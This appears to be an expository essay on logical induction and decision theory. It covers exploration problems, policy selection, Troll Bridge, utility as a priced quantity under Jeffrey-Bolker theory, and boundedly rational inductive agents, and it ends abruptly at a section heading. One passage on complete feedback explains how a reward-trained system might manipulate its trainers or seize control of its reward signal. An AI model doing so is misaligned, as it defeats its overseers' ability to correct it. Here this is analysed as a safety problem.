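Logical induction has a similar problem, but the incentives differ. The dishonest expert profits from lying, while Garrabrant's rich trader gains nothing from its false price and only avoids a loss. That is enough for the false price to survive, because the logical induction criterion rules out only unlimited profits. Chen and colleagues also describe how a company can avoid random choices by asking a single expert to recommend an action and aligning her pay with its interests. The company then gets advice but doesn't learn what each option would bring.

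### Exploring is different from choosing

Even if exploration did no harm in itself, it could mislead the agent about what an action will lead to, because the same action can have different consequences when the exploration rule requires it than when the agent takes it because it looks best.

Garrabrant changes the payoff to the dollars taken plus 100 × P_n("the agent takes the $5"), again scaled down to between 0 and 1. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already rewarded those it expects to turn down some of the money. Here the predictor is the agent's own market.

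| Price of "the agent takes the $5" | Payoff from taking $5 | Payoff from taking $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $104 | $109 |
| 0.01 | $6 | $11 |

Exploring doesn't change the price, so taking the $10 is better by $5 at either price. The agent therefore learns to take the $10. The market learns to predict this, and the agent ends up with about $11 a day when it could have had $104.

Some decision theorists would defend the agent, since each day's choice comes too late to affect that day's price. Garrabrant treats the result as a failure, and the prisoner's dilemma makes his view more persuasive. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the agent's opponent has similar computing power and tries to imitate it. If both start by cooperating, the agent gains from its exploratory defections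 because the opponent can't foresee them. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect it, and both end up worse off.

### Acting as if a result were still unknown

Garrabrant's other obstacle is information that an agent would do better to ignore. Each day, a bit b is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows b. A much more powerful predictor does not, but it can work out what the agent would do for either value. The agent receives the dollars it takes. If b = 1, it also receives up to $100, in proportion to the predictor's confidence that the agent would have taken the $5 if b had been 0. This problem is a form of counterfactual mugging. With an accurate predictor, the payoffs are as follows.

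| Policy | If b = 0 | If b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take $5 if b = 0, $10 if b = 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
| Always take $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |

If the agent sees that b is 1, its action now doesn't affect what it would have done otherwise, so it takes the $10. If it sees that b is 0, no reward is available, so it also takes the $10. It therefore averages $10. Before learning b, the agent would have wanted to commit to the policy in the middle row, so it has a reason to replace its own decision rule.

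Garrabrant argues that the pattern is common, though this example looks contrived. People who might later have a secret to keep may refuse to answer certain questions even when they have nothing to hide, so that a refusal reveals nothing. Each refusal does some social harm, but the policy is worthwhile overall. Much of poker works the same way.

A Bayesian reasoner can handle such cases with updateless decision theory. It uses the probabilities it had before any observation to choose a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each thing it might observe. A logical inductor has no suitable prior for this if b is the result of a computation, such as whether a distant digit of π is even. Its prices from before the computation also lack most of what it has since learned about reasoning, and Garrabrant knew of no way to remove its knowledge of b and keep the rest.

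### Letting an early market choose the policy

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed going back to an earlier market anyway and giving it only part of the decision. To act on day n, the agent first consults the market of a much earlier day f(n), for example log n. With logarithms to base 2, the market of day 20 makes the choice for day 1,000,000. The procedure has four steps:

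1. List some policies. Each is a program that takes the prices of day n and outputs an action.
2. For each policy, find the early market's expected payoff given that the agent adopts it.
3. Adopt the policy with the highest expected payoff, except on occasional exploration days, when the agent picks one at random.
4. Run that policy on the prices of day n.

Most of the computation still happens in the later market. A policy may be "take the action with the highest expected payoff at the later market's prices", and the early market is then used only to evaluate whether that policy is good.

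The early market may not yet trade in sentences about a number as large as n, so it estimates the payoff for an unspecified day x with f(x) = f(n). The list of policies must grow to eventually include the best one, but it must grow slowly. On a long list, the policy with the highest estimated payoff would tend to be one that the market had overestimated. Traders can correct this by betting against all the policies with estimates close to the highest, provided they have time to find them.

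Exploration solves the problem of choosing between $5 and $10, as before. In the problem with the bit, if b depends on a digit of π that the early market can't compute, that market gives b = 0 and b = 1 about equal probability, so the policy that averages $57.50 has the highest expected payoff. A similar argument applies to a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor can run the market only up to some day between f(n) and n. This predictor can reproduce the choice of policy, so the agent gains by choosing a policy that the predictor will reward.

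Results for the prisoner's dilemma are less definite. Demski suggests that agents might settle on cooperating with a probability slightly higher than the market's probability that the other player will cooperate. This isn't an equilibrium, because a player facing such an agent does better by cooperating slightly less.

If f grows quickly, the early market's prices may already reflect the fact that the agent ought to ignore. In one of Demski's examples, an agent's creator runs it only after checking that it will plant flowers, which the agent dislikes but prefers to never existing. If the agent's axioms are enough for the early prices to reflect that it exists, those prices give it no reason to plant any. If f grows slowly, the agent's policies will be chosen using absurd prices for a very long time. Demski called the method "a dirty trick" and offered no principle for choosing f.

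Most of the replies were about this choice. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the beginning and decide immediately how to respond. Demski answered that the earliest prices aren't good enough for the agent to recognise the problems. Paul Christiano thought the proposal was close to an existing form of updateless decision theory. Demski agreed that it probably solves no additional problems, but said that it has a precise definition and that f sets how far back the agent goes.

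Years later, Richard Ngo suggested adding a stage, so that the market of day f(f(n)) decides how to use the market of day f(n). Martín Soto objected that extra stages still leave a trade-off between using a market so early that it has taken in too little information and one so late that it has taken in too much. He argued that nobody can say where to stop without already knowing which information to ignore. This seems logically right to me, though it leaves open whether some choices of f work well in practice.

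*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* ends with a further reservation, that the agent's choice of policy is final even if more thought would reveal a better one. A clever policy might include a search for improvements to itself, but relying on the early market doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose such a policy.

### Troll Bridge

Policy selection still relies on exploration, and Demski described a problem that penalizes exploration. An agent gets 5 for staying off a bridge and 10 for crossing it. But if it crosses because of its exploration rule, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. *Troll Bridge*, a later post, describes this condition as crossing "for a dumb reason".

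An agent that starts out pessimistic will cross only when exploring, and each explosion will seem to confirm its pessimism. Demski credits mainly Eisenstat with the argument that an optimistic agent also ends up refusing to cross. The argument uses Löb's theorem, by which Γ proves φ whenever it proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true". Here, φ is the sentence "if the agent crosses, its payoff is 0".

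1. Suppose that the early market has received a proof of φ.
2. If its prices are nearly coherent, it expects about 0 from crossing and 5 from staying off, so it selects a policy that stays off.
3. If the agent crosses all the same, it must be exploring. The troll then blows up the bridge and the payoff is 0, so φ is true.
4. Γ can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that φ is true if φ is provable. By Löb's theorem, Γ proves φ.

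Once that proof reaches the early market, the agent crosses the bridge only when exploring, although an ordinary decision to cross would have yielded 10. A slower-growing f only delays this, because any f that keeps growing eventually reaches the day when the proof arrives.

Demski had not checked the proof in detail. Christiano doubted it and suggested examining a market where a trader with 90% of the initial money wants to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to 1 as soon as a proof appears, the proof would bankrupt that trader. *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) supports the pessimistic view but does not settle the matter. It finds that a market with such jumps probably does converge to refusing to cross, and that the ordinary 2016 version has a different loophole that appears to allow the same failure.

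An observer outside the problem can imagine a different agent in this one's place and see what would happen if it crossed. The agent has only its conditional expectations, and Troll Bridge suggests that these can be wrong even when the agent reasons correctly from its axioms. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski later proposed estimating the results of actions separately from conditional expectations. The two estimates would agree in situations that actually arise but could differ in hypothetical ones, such as crossing the bridge. Demski had not yet found a concrete way to construct these separate estimates. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) offered a different answer, a theory of choice for agents that are not logically omniscient.

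## From 2020: utility as a priced quantity

Every decision rule so far has used a formula U for the agent's payoff. Such a formula is easy to write when the agent only collects $5 or $10, but nobody knows how to write one for an agent that should care about what people care about. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argued that a rational agent can do without the formula by treating utility as one more unknown number and letting a market estimate it.

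### The view that Demski attacks

Demski calls his target "reductive utility". It combines three claims:

1. A world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, such as the position and momentum of every particle, and beliefs are about which world is the actual one.
2. An agent's preferences come from a utility function, which gives each world a number.
3. The utility function is computable, so a program that reads a description of a world can work out its utility to any precision.

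The second claim implies that an agent who knew all the physical facts about a world could not be uncertain about how good it is. If the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, its utility function also has to detect them in an arrangement of particles.

The third claim excludes some simple preferences, although it seems harmless because an agent has to be able to use its utility function. The description of a world may be infinitely long, and a program reads only a finite part of it before answering, so the unread part can't make much difference to the answer.

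In Demski's example, an agent may press a button on any day. Its utility is 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. We can describe a world as a string of digits with a 1 on the day of the press, such as 0000001…. To compute the utility, a program would have to read the string until it found a 1, then output 10. If every digit were 0, it would read forever. It couldn't stop after a million zeros and output −10, because the next digit might be a 1. So no program computes this utility function, even though the preference takes one sentence to state.

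A defender of reductive utility may want to exclude such preferences, because they lead to paradoxes about procrastination. Demski prefers a theory that allows them. Another response, raised in the comments, is to describe the worlds differently. If the first digit records whether the agent ever presses the button, a program can read off the utility immediately. Demski answered that this scheme also allows a string that fits no world, a 1 followed by zeros forever. That string matters for logical inductors.

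Demski admitted in a reply on the same page that he had made the reductive view more extreme than necessary and had treated separate questions as one. For instance, one can give up computable utility functions while keeping worlds. He also credited most of the ideas to Richard Jeffrey, who had them decades earlier.

### Desirability without worlds

In Jeffrey's decision theory, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatized in the 1960s, an agent values propositions directly. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with Savage's example of a refreshing swim with friends. In Savage's theory, the swim can be an outcome with a fixed utility. Broome objects that the swimmer might get cramp and might then drown, so the swim's value to her depends on how likely she thinks these things are.

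The central rule concerns two propositions A and B that cannot both be true. Writing P for probability and D for desirability,

D(A or B) = [P(A) D(A) + P(B) D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose A has probability 0.2 and desirability 0.9, while B has probability 0.3 and desirability 0.4. Then the desirability of "A or B" is (0.18 + 0.12) ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, which is closer to 0.4 than to 0.9 because B is more likely. Schwarz points out in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that this desirability should rise if the agent learns that A, the better one, is more likely than B. If the two probabilities swap, it becomes (0.27 + 0.08) ÷ 0.5 = 0.7.

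The rule does not refer to complete worlds. Bolker's axioms require that the agent can always divide a proposition further, as "I swim" divides into swimming with and without cramp, so no proposition is specific enough to pick out a single world, although Broome describes propositions as sets of possible worlds. For Demski this is the main attraction, because an agent can compare events it can think about without first evaluating the whole universe.

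This approach also lets the agent handle the button, because it needs only a probability that it will ever press the button, which it revises each day. Demski suggests starting with a probability of ½ for never pressing, ¼ for pressing on day 1, ⅛ for day 2, and so on.

| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6.0 |
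| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −10.0 |

Each row is quick to compute, but no program can compute the utility of a whole string. Demski remarks that an agent with these beliefs would press the button immediately. He offers the example only to show that an agent can keep its expectations consistent without a computable utility function.

### How far preferences fix the numbers

Bolker's theorem starts from preferences and recovers the numbers. As Broome presents it, the agent ranks every proposition except the contradiction, and the ranking is continuous in a certain sense. Two further axioms do most of the work:

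- Averaging: if A and B cannot both be true and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, it is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B".
- Impartiality: suppose the agent is indifferent between A and B. To test whether they are equally probable, combine each with a third proposition C that is better or worse than both, and see whether the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C". The axiom requires this test to give the same result for every suitable C.

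If the preferences meet these axioms, some probability P and desirability D represent them and obey the averaging formula. Other pairs represent the same preferences equally well. Suppose we set the desirability of a tautology to 0. For any positive number *a*, and any number *c* that keeps the new probabilities positive, we can then replace P and D with

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + c D(A)) and D′(A) = a D(A) / (1 + c D(A)).

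Take three propositions of which exactly one is true, and let *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.5. This choice is allowed if no proposition has a desirability of −2 or less.

| Proposition | P | D | P′ | D′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.50 | −0.60 | 0.35 | −0.86 |
| A or B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| B or C | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.71 | −0.25 |

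Both versions rank all the propositions in the same order. An observer who knows only the agent's preferences can't tell whether it considers C moderately bad and gives it probability 0.50, or considers C worse and gives it probability 0.35. The ambiguity disappears only if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. In that case *c* must be 0, so the probabilities are fixed and only the zero point and unit of desirability can be chosen freely.

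Savage's theory constrains probabilities and utilities more than Jeffrey's because it uses more preferences, including preferences about impossible gambles, such as a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather. In Jeffrey's theory, each proposition keeps the probability the agent actually gives it. In a discussion of Demski's earlier post *Probability Is Real and Value Is Complex*, the resulting looseness is counted in favour of Jeffrey's theory because people also have some "wiggle room" between what they believe and what they want.

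### Adding an unknown utility to the market

Jeffrey's theory doesn't help with logical uncertainty by itself, because it treats equivalent propositions as one proposition. They have the same desirability from the start, so an agent that satisfies the theory must be logically omniscient. Demski therefore prefers to base his position on logical induction. In this position, the agent may revise its expectations however it likes, as long as nobody can too easily run a Dutch book against it, and utility is a logically uncertain variable instead of a function.

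Demski only sketched this step, but the 2016 theorems are enough to work out a basic version. We can add a new constant u to the language of Γ, with the single axiom that u is a number from 0 to 1. The formula "ν = u" is then a logically uncertain variable, because Γ proves that exactly one number satisfies it.

For a sentence A, let u · 1(A) be the variable that equals u if A is true and 0 if A is false. Define the desirability of A as

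D(A) = E_∞(u · 1(A)) / P_∞(A).

The division is possible for every sentence that Γ does not refute, because a logical inductor's limit price is 0 only for refuted sentences. This closely matches Jeffrey's theory, where Broome shows that the averaging axiom rules out probability 0 for everything except the contradiction. D(A) stays between 0 and 1 because u · 1(A) never exceeds 1(A).

The averaging rule follows in four steps. Let A and B be sentences that Γ does not refute, and suppose Γ proves that they are not both true.

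1. Γ proves that u · 1(A or B) = u · 1(A) + u · 1(B). If A is true, both sides equal u, and likewise for B. If neither is true, both sides equal 0.
2. By the linearity of expectations, E_∞(u · 1(A or B)) = E_∞(u · 1(A)) + E_∞(u · 1(B)).
3. By the definition of D, the right-hand side is P_∞(A) D(A) + P_∞(B) D(B).
4. Limit prices are coherent, so P_∞(A or B) = P_∞(A) + P_∞(B). Dividing the sum in step 3 by this number gives Jeffrey's formula.

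Equal desirability for equivalent sentences takes two steps. Suppose Γ proves that A is true if and only if A′ is true.

1. Γ then proves that u · 1(A) = u · 1(A′), so the two variables have the same limiting expectation.
2. A and A′ also have the same limit price, so D(A) = D(A′).

So the construction extends from credences to utilities in the limit. The prices of u · 1(A) and u · 1(A′) become equal in the limit even if nothing ever settles how good A is. A trader who buys u · 1(A) and sells the same amount of u · 1(A′) holds a bundle worth 0 in every consistent world, whatever u is. If their prices differed forever, the trader could make unlimited profits without anyone learning the value of u.

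The result also resembles Jeffrey's theory in that no sentence is maximally specific. If Γ contains arithmetic and does not refute A, then by Gödel's theorem some sentence is independent of Γ and A together, so A can always be split into more specific sentences. Bolker's theorem doesn't apply, because it requires the agent to rank certain infinite combinations of propositions that no single sentence expresses. But the theorem is needed only to derive numbers from preferences, and here the market supplies the numbers, so an observer can also separate probability from desirability.

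In Demski's version, D(A) is the average value of u over the logically consistent worlds where A is true, weighted by the limit prices. These worlds assign truth values to sentences such as "u > 0.5", so a program can compute u from them to any precision. The definition therefore doesn't need physical worlds, but u is still a function on logical ones. The definition works for the button because each world includes a separate truth value for "the agent presses the button on some day", much as in the scheme with an extra first digit.

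### What fixes u

The axiom that u is between 0 and 1 doesn't connect u to anything else. Suppose Γ leaves open whether a valley floods, and two logical inductors both converge to a probability of 0.1 for a flood.

| | First inductor | Second inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Desirability of a flood | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Desirability of no flood | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Overall expected utility | 0.73 | 0.36 |

Both inductors obey the averaging rule and value equivalent sentences alike in the limit, but the second still rates a flood as good. A trader who finds this absurd can sell u · 1(flood) every day, but this doesn't exploit the market, because worlds where the valley floods and u is 1 always remain plausible. Selling an independent sentence that the market prices at 0.50 every day fails to exploit it for the same reason, since worlds where the sentence is true always remain plausible.

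These differences come from details such as the order in which the algorithm lists traders and how much money each one has. They are much larger than the ambiguity in Jeffrey's theory, where every version represents the same preferences, because the two inductors here have opposite preferences. In the comments on his post, Demski said that shares of utility that never pay out are like collectors' items, which have a market price because people trade them. He called the result "fully subjective utility".

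Only the deductive process can narrow this down. It might reveal an axiom such as "if the valley floods, then u < 0.2", after which no inductor can settle on 0.9. Anyone who could supply enough axioms to determine u in every situation would already have written a utility function. The proposal is more useful when people can state some constraints on what they value but not all of them. The market's prices then have to be consistent with the consequences of those constraints, including ones nobody has worked out, and the rest of its prices are guesses.

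Even with a sensible u, D(A) measures how good it would be to learn that A is true, which isn't always a guide to action. Broome illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think alike. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that your twin will act as you do. The desirability of being nice is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the desirability of being nasty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But whatever your twin does, you would get more by being nasty. Broome concludes that this objection damages Jeffrey's theory as an account of decision but not as an account of value. The derivation above therefore gives an agent values for sentences, but it doesn't solve the problems about choosing actions.

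### Kosoy's review

Vanessa Kosoy reviewed the post for a retrospective on the best writing of 2020 and agreed that one of the problems Demski raised is real. If utility is a function of particles, an agent has to rebuild its values whenever it adopts a new theory of physics. But Kosoy considered Jeffrey's theory only a hint of a solution. In Kosoy's view, a complete solution would specify the language of the agent's propositions and how observations change their desirabilities, and would include theorems strong enough to guide behaviour. Kosoy thought Demski expected logical induction to provide all this but had not shown that it could.

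The derivation with u answers part of the objection. The language is that of Γ, the market provides the rule for revising desirabilities, and the theorems on expectations give the averaging rule. The derivation still lacks a theorem that an agent acting on these desirabilities will do well. The example with $5 and $10 shows that an agent using a market's conditional expectations can do badly forever, so any such theorem would need further assumptions.

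Kosoy also argues that one can solve the problem about physics without giving up utility functions, and her own solution is infra-Bayesian physicalism. In infra-Bayesian theories, an agent's beliefs are a set of probability distributions instead of one, and the agent judges an option by its lowest expected utility over the set. If an option has utility 1 when a bridge holds and 0 otherwise, and the distributions give probabilities from 0.3 to 0.6 that it will hold, the option is worth 0.3. In the physicalist version, utility depends on which computations the universe runs and what their results are, so the agent can revise its physics and keep its utility function.

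Kosoy acknowledges that the theory's monotonicity principle, under which running an additional computation can never make things worse, makes it difficult to represent an agent who thinks it would be better if some suffering mind did not exist. Kosoy's proposal therefore gives a precise account of what utility depends on but restricts what an agent can value. Demski's proposal allows almost any values but does not specify where those values come from.

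In her third objection, Kosoy doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions. She thinks researchers should first understand the computable case, which they are far from doing. She adds that Demski's calculation for the button works only because he chose a convenient probability distribution. Suppose instead that somebody picks a computer program by tossing coins, and the agent presses the button when the program halts. It's easy to simulate this process for any number of days, but the probability that the agent ever presses the button is Chaitin's constant, the chance that a random program halts, and no program can compute it to arbitrary precision.

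A logical inductor would still give an estimate every day, and the estimates would converge, but not necessarily to the right number, because a theory like Peano arithmetic can establish only finitely many digits of Chaitin's constant. Demski's method therefore keeps the agent's calculations computable by giving up any guarantee that its expectations become accurate. That seems to me a fair trade for a limited reasoner, but it weakens the claim that the theory handles uncomputable preferences easily.

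In the comments on the post, Kosoy pointed out that preferences like the one about the button may also leave the agent with no best policy. If pressing on day *n* has utility 1 − 1/*n* and never pressing has utility 0, pressing on any given day is worse than pressing on the next. Demski replied that he wanted to allow as many coherent preferences as possible, to avoid excluding some that people actually have. He would aim for a limit on the agent's losses instead of an optimal policy.

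Demski and Kosoy also disagreed about whether human values will ever fit a fixed set of concepts. Demski imagined someone trying to reconcile the outlooks of a classical economist and a hippie, who describe the world in different terms. He thought this kind of philosophical work might never be complete, just as a logical inductor never finishes revising its prices. Kosoy saw no reason why mathematics should determine how to reconcile such outlooks. In her view, human preferences simply change over time, and an AI has to learn how they change.

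### An agent that puts the button off forever

In the simple version of the button problem, any doubt about pressing later is a reason to press now. Demski concedes that an agent built on logical induction could procrastinate forever if waiting has some benefit.

For example, suppose the agent gets a utility of 6 if it presses the button before a certain program halts and 10 if it presses afterwards. Never pressing still gives −10. The program runs forever, but Γ can't prove this. The agent considers a plan to wait until the program halts and then press. If the price of "the program halts" is 0.9, the plan has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, compared with 6 for pressing now. The agent waits, and if the price stays above 0.8, it waits forever and gets −10.

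The market's prices do adjust to some extent as the program keeps running. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor eventually gives a probability near 0 to a program like this halting within any computable period, such as the next 2ⁿ steps. But Γ doesn't refute "the program halts", so the limit price of that sentence is above 0, and the criterion allows it to be 0.9.

These beliefs are consistent because in some consistent worlds the program halts after a non-standard number of steps, larger than any ordinary number. In those worlds, "the agent presses the button on some day" is true, but "the agent presses the button on day n" is false for every ordinary number n. This corresponds to the earlier string of a 1 followed by endless zeros, which Demski had dismissed because it fits no real world. A logical inductor can't rule it out, and the agent may base its whole plan on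 it.

The agent believes it has examined its decision-making as well as it can, and concludes that it will probably press the button eventually. Demski accepts that such reasoning is fallible and doesn't think coherence can rule it out. But people who built such a system would want it to stop behaving this way, so he treats this as an alignment problem and asks what feedback they could give.

### Feedback about utility

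The simplest kind of feedback is a reward. Demski suggested in the comments that shares in utility could pay out in instalments as rewards arrive. Suppose an axiom defines u as r₁/2 + r₂/4 + r₃/8 + …, where rₙ is the reward on day n and lies between 0 and 1. After ten days, the remaining terms can add at most 1/1024, so the rewards received so far determine u to within about 0.001. Any two inductors that receive the same rewards must agree on u in the limit.

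That removes the arbitrariness, but it brings back the kind of utility that the reductive view allowed, in which the distant future makes little difference. Rewards of this kind can't express the preference about the button, because there is no day on which the agent could receive a penalty for never having pressed it. But Demski imagines a person watching the agent and shouting at it to push the button now, and argues that a system for learning values should take account of such a judgement.

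A judgement like that is not an axiom, and the person may be wrong. Later in 2020, Demski defended Jeffrey's view that evidence need not make anything certain. In a betting market, an ordinary observation acts like a judge settling a contract, and the contract's price jumps to 1. Softer evidence moves the price only part of the way. Feedback about utility could work similarly. If a person says an outcome was worse than its price implied, that comment could lower the price without fixing it at a final value.

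Demski has since proposed "complete feedback", in which the people training the system can add any trader to the market. He contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where a system learns only from rewards and what it observes. Such a system may come to treat "whatever the trainers will reward" as the definition of good. This hypothesis predicts every reward correctly, so no reward can count against it, and a system that acts on it has reason to manipulate the trainers or seize control of the reward signal. With complete feedback, trainers could add a trader that bets on low utility whenever the system manipulates them, or one that reverses the trades of a trader they distrust.

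This lets people influence u without fully defining it, but only if they notice what needs correcting. A trader with enough money could still make bets that lead the system to manipulate its trainers into supporting those bets. Demski therefore presents complete feedback as necessary for safety, in some sense, but far from sufficient, and he also wants the system to learn which feedback is legitimate.

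One reader objected that a logically uncertain variable doesn't represent a desire. The market's prices are expectations about what will happen, and the reader thought changing them was more like changing a person's habits than changing what the person wants. A system that acts on its own predictions can also make several different predictions come true. For example, it will be right whether it predicts that it will stand up or that it will stay seated, so something other than accuracy has to determine which prediction it makes.

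Demski answered with the example of a program that learns to solve mazes by estimating the value of each position. The estimates are predictions in a statistical sense, but they function as values because the program uses them to choose its moves. This reply is reasonable for u, which is a utility because of its role in the agent's decisions. The reader's point about self-confirming predictions still holds, and Demski largely agreed with it. The 2016 algorithm takes the first suitable prices its search finds, so a designer would have to add a rule for choosing among suitable prices.

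All of this treats u as a fixed number that the agent gradually learns about. But people also seem to refine their values in ways that don't look like discovering a fixed number. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends Jeffrey's theory to cover such refinements. By the value-of-information theorem, an agent never expects to do worse by getting free information before it chooses, and the paper proves a counterpart for refining values. An agent that meets the paper's conditions therefore has a reason to welcome some changes to its values, which agents with fixed utility functions normally have a reason to resist.

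### When two descriptions have different utilities

Equivalent sentences have equal desirabilities in the limit, but the agent has to act on a particular day. On day n, it estimates the desirability of A as E_n(u · 1(A)) / P_n(A), and its estimate for an equivalent sentence may differ. For example, let A be "the relief valve opens tonight" and A′ be "the control program outputs 1 on tonight's readings". If the axioms describe how the program controls the valve, the two sentences are provably equivalent, but the proof requires tracing a long computation, so the agent's estimates for them may still differ on day n.

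| | A | A′ |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation of u · 1(sentence) | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Price of the sentence | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Estimated utility | 0.70 | 0.50 |

If some alternative has a utility of 0.60, the agent prefers opening the valve under the first description and the alternative under the second. Unless the two options are equally good, one of these choices is a mistake. Someone who knows that the descriptions are equivalent can control the agent's choice by picking which description to present.

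The 2016 theorems imply that the two estimates converge, but don't bound how long this takes for a single pair. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of pairs, and the sentences' prices stay above some fixed positive number, then the estimates for the nth pair on day n also get closer as n grows. This guarantee is therefore least reliable for actions the agent rarely takes.

The agent can avoid some of the loss when a proof of equivalence has already appeared in the deductive process. It can look up the proof and use one estimate for both sentences, so its choice no longer depends on the wording. The proof doesn't help it decide whether that estimate should be 0.70, 0.50 or something in between.

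When nobody has found a proof, the agent can't remove the gap in this way. If no one else knows about the equivalence either, the agent may lose a little by choosing badly, but nobody can exploit it. An opponent with much more computing power could find such equivalences and present each option under whichever description suited them, and the logical induction criterion doesn't protect the agent against this.

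The number of decisions also matters. An agent that prices similar contracts every day can make up for early mistakes because the gaps shrink over the sequence, but this doesn't help an agent that must decide only once whether to open a valve on a dam.

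## From 2022: learning systems that price rewards and estimates

When utility is a constant u in the language of Γ, a market can settle on almost any value for a flood, because the value of u is never revealed. One solution is to price only rewards that the agent actually receives, as Oesterheld and colleagues do in their theory of boundedly rational inductive agents (BRIAs). The theory keeps logical induction's contest between efficient programs but does not use logical sentences.

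### Promises and tests

In each round the agent sees a finite list of options, picks one, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also states an estimate of the reward before receiving it. The setting defines a reward only for the option the agent picks, so the agent needs no expectations about the others.

A hypothesis is a program with the same two outputs. Each round it recommends an option and promises a reward for it. The designer chooses which hypotheses to consider, for example every program that runs within some time limit. A BRIA then meets two conditions:

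1. No lasting overestimation: the average of estimate minus reward tends to 0 or below as the rounds go on.
2. Coverage: suppose a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. Then the agent must keep testing it by taking options it recommends, and its record must fall without limit. The record is the total reward in those tests minus the total it promised.

Either condition alone is trivial to satisfy. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and if an agent always estimates 1, no hypothesis can promise more than its estimate. An agent that satisfies both must earn about as much as any reliable hypothesis promises.

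Suppose in round t the agent chooses between a sure amount x_t and a bet that pays 1 if the 2^t-th binary digit of π is 1. Assume neither the agent nor any hypothesis can predict these digits better than chance.

1. The hypothesis "take the sure amount, promise x_t" always delivers exactly what it promises, so its record stays at 0. From some round on, the agent's estimate must be at least x_t.
2. The hypothesis "take the bet, promise 0.49" gains about 0.01 per test, so its record rises. The agent's estimate must therefore also reach 0.49, and by the same argument 0.499 and so on.
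3. By the first condition, the agent's average reward has to keep up with these estimates. It can only manage this by taking the bet when x_t is below 0.5 and the sure amount when x_t is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

This is how a sensible person would bet, and the agent gets there without ever stating a probability for a digit.

Oesterheld and colleagues show why the agent needs promises and cannot simply follow whichever program has earned the highest average reward. A program that always takes the best option will look bad if the agent happens to test it in rounds where every option is poor. A promise corrects for this by giving the agent a standard for that particular round.

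### An auction that meets both conditions

Every hypothesis has some wealth, which starts at 0 in the original algorithm. Each round has four steps:

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance. In one version, hypothesis number i gets 1/(n × i²) in round n.

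Suppose one option always pays 0.5 and another always pays 0.2. A hypothesis called Steady recommends the first and promises 0.5. Another, called Boaster, recommends the second and promises 0.9. To keep the arithmetic short, this example starts both hypotheses with a wealth of 1 and ignores the allowance for the first few rounds.

| Round | Steady's bid | Boaster's bid | Winner | Reward | Boaster's wealth afterwards |
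|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Boaster | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Steady | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Steady | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Steady keeps winning until the allowance has brought Boaster's wealth back above 0.5. Boaster then wins once, loses about 0.3, and drops out again. If Boaster is second on the list, its allowance in round n is 1/(4n), so the round number must grow by a factor of about 3.3 before it can win again. Its wins might come around rounds 100, 330 and 1,100. The tests never stop, but they take up a smaller and smaller share of the rounds.

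The first condition holds because no hypothesis can bid more than its wealth. Wealth therefore never falls below 0, so the agent's overestimates can't add up to more than the total allowance. With the allowance above, that limit is about 24 after a million rounds, or 0.000024 per round. The second condition holds because a hypothesis that promises more than the agent's estimate must have less than 1 left. Its allowance adds up without limit, so it must have lost the rest in tests.

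The bound on overestimation applies in every round, whereas the logical induction criterion permits absurd prices for the first million days. Coverage is still guaranteed only in the long run. With this allowance, the thousandth hypothesis on the list would need more than 10^200,000 rounds to save up 0.5, however good its advice. An allowance that shrinks like 1/√n instead of 1/n would cut this to about 60 billion rounds, but would let the agent overestimate by up to 0.003 per round over the first million rounds.

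The auction also deals with Garrabrant's problem of the $5 and the $10, in which a rich trader kept the agent from taking the $10 by holding down its price. In the auction, no hypothesis can lower another's bid, so "take the $10, promise 1" only has to save slightly more than 0.5 to outbid "take the $5, promise 0.5". It then pays about 0.5, receives 1, and soon has enough to win every round.

The algorithm also takes much less computation than the 2016 one. If every hypothesis runs within some time limit, the agent's running time needs to exceed that limit only by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. The agent can't be as fast as its hypotheses, because otherwise one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent could never test that promise, because it would always take some other option. A trader with enough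 running time to compute a logical inductor's prices in advance can exploit it in much the same way.

### What a BRIA learns to do

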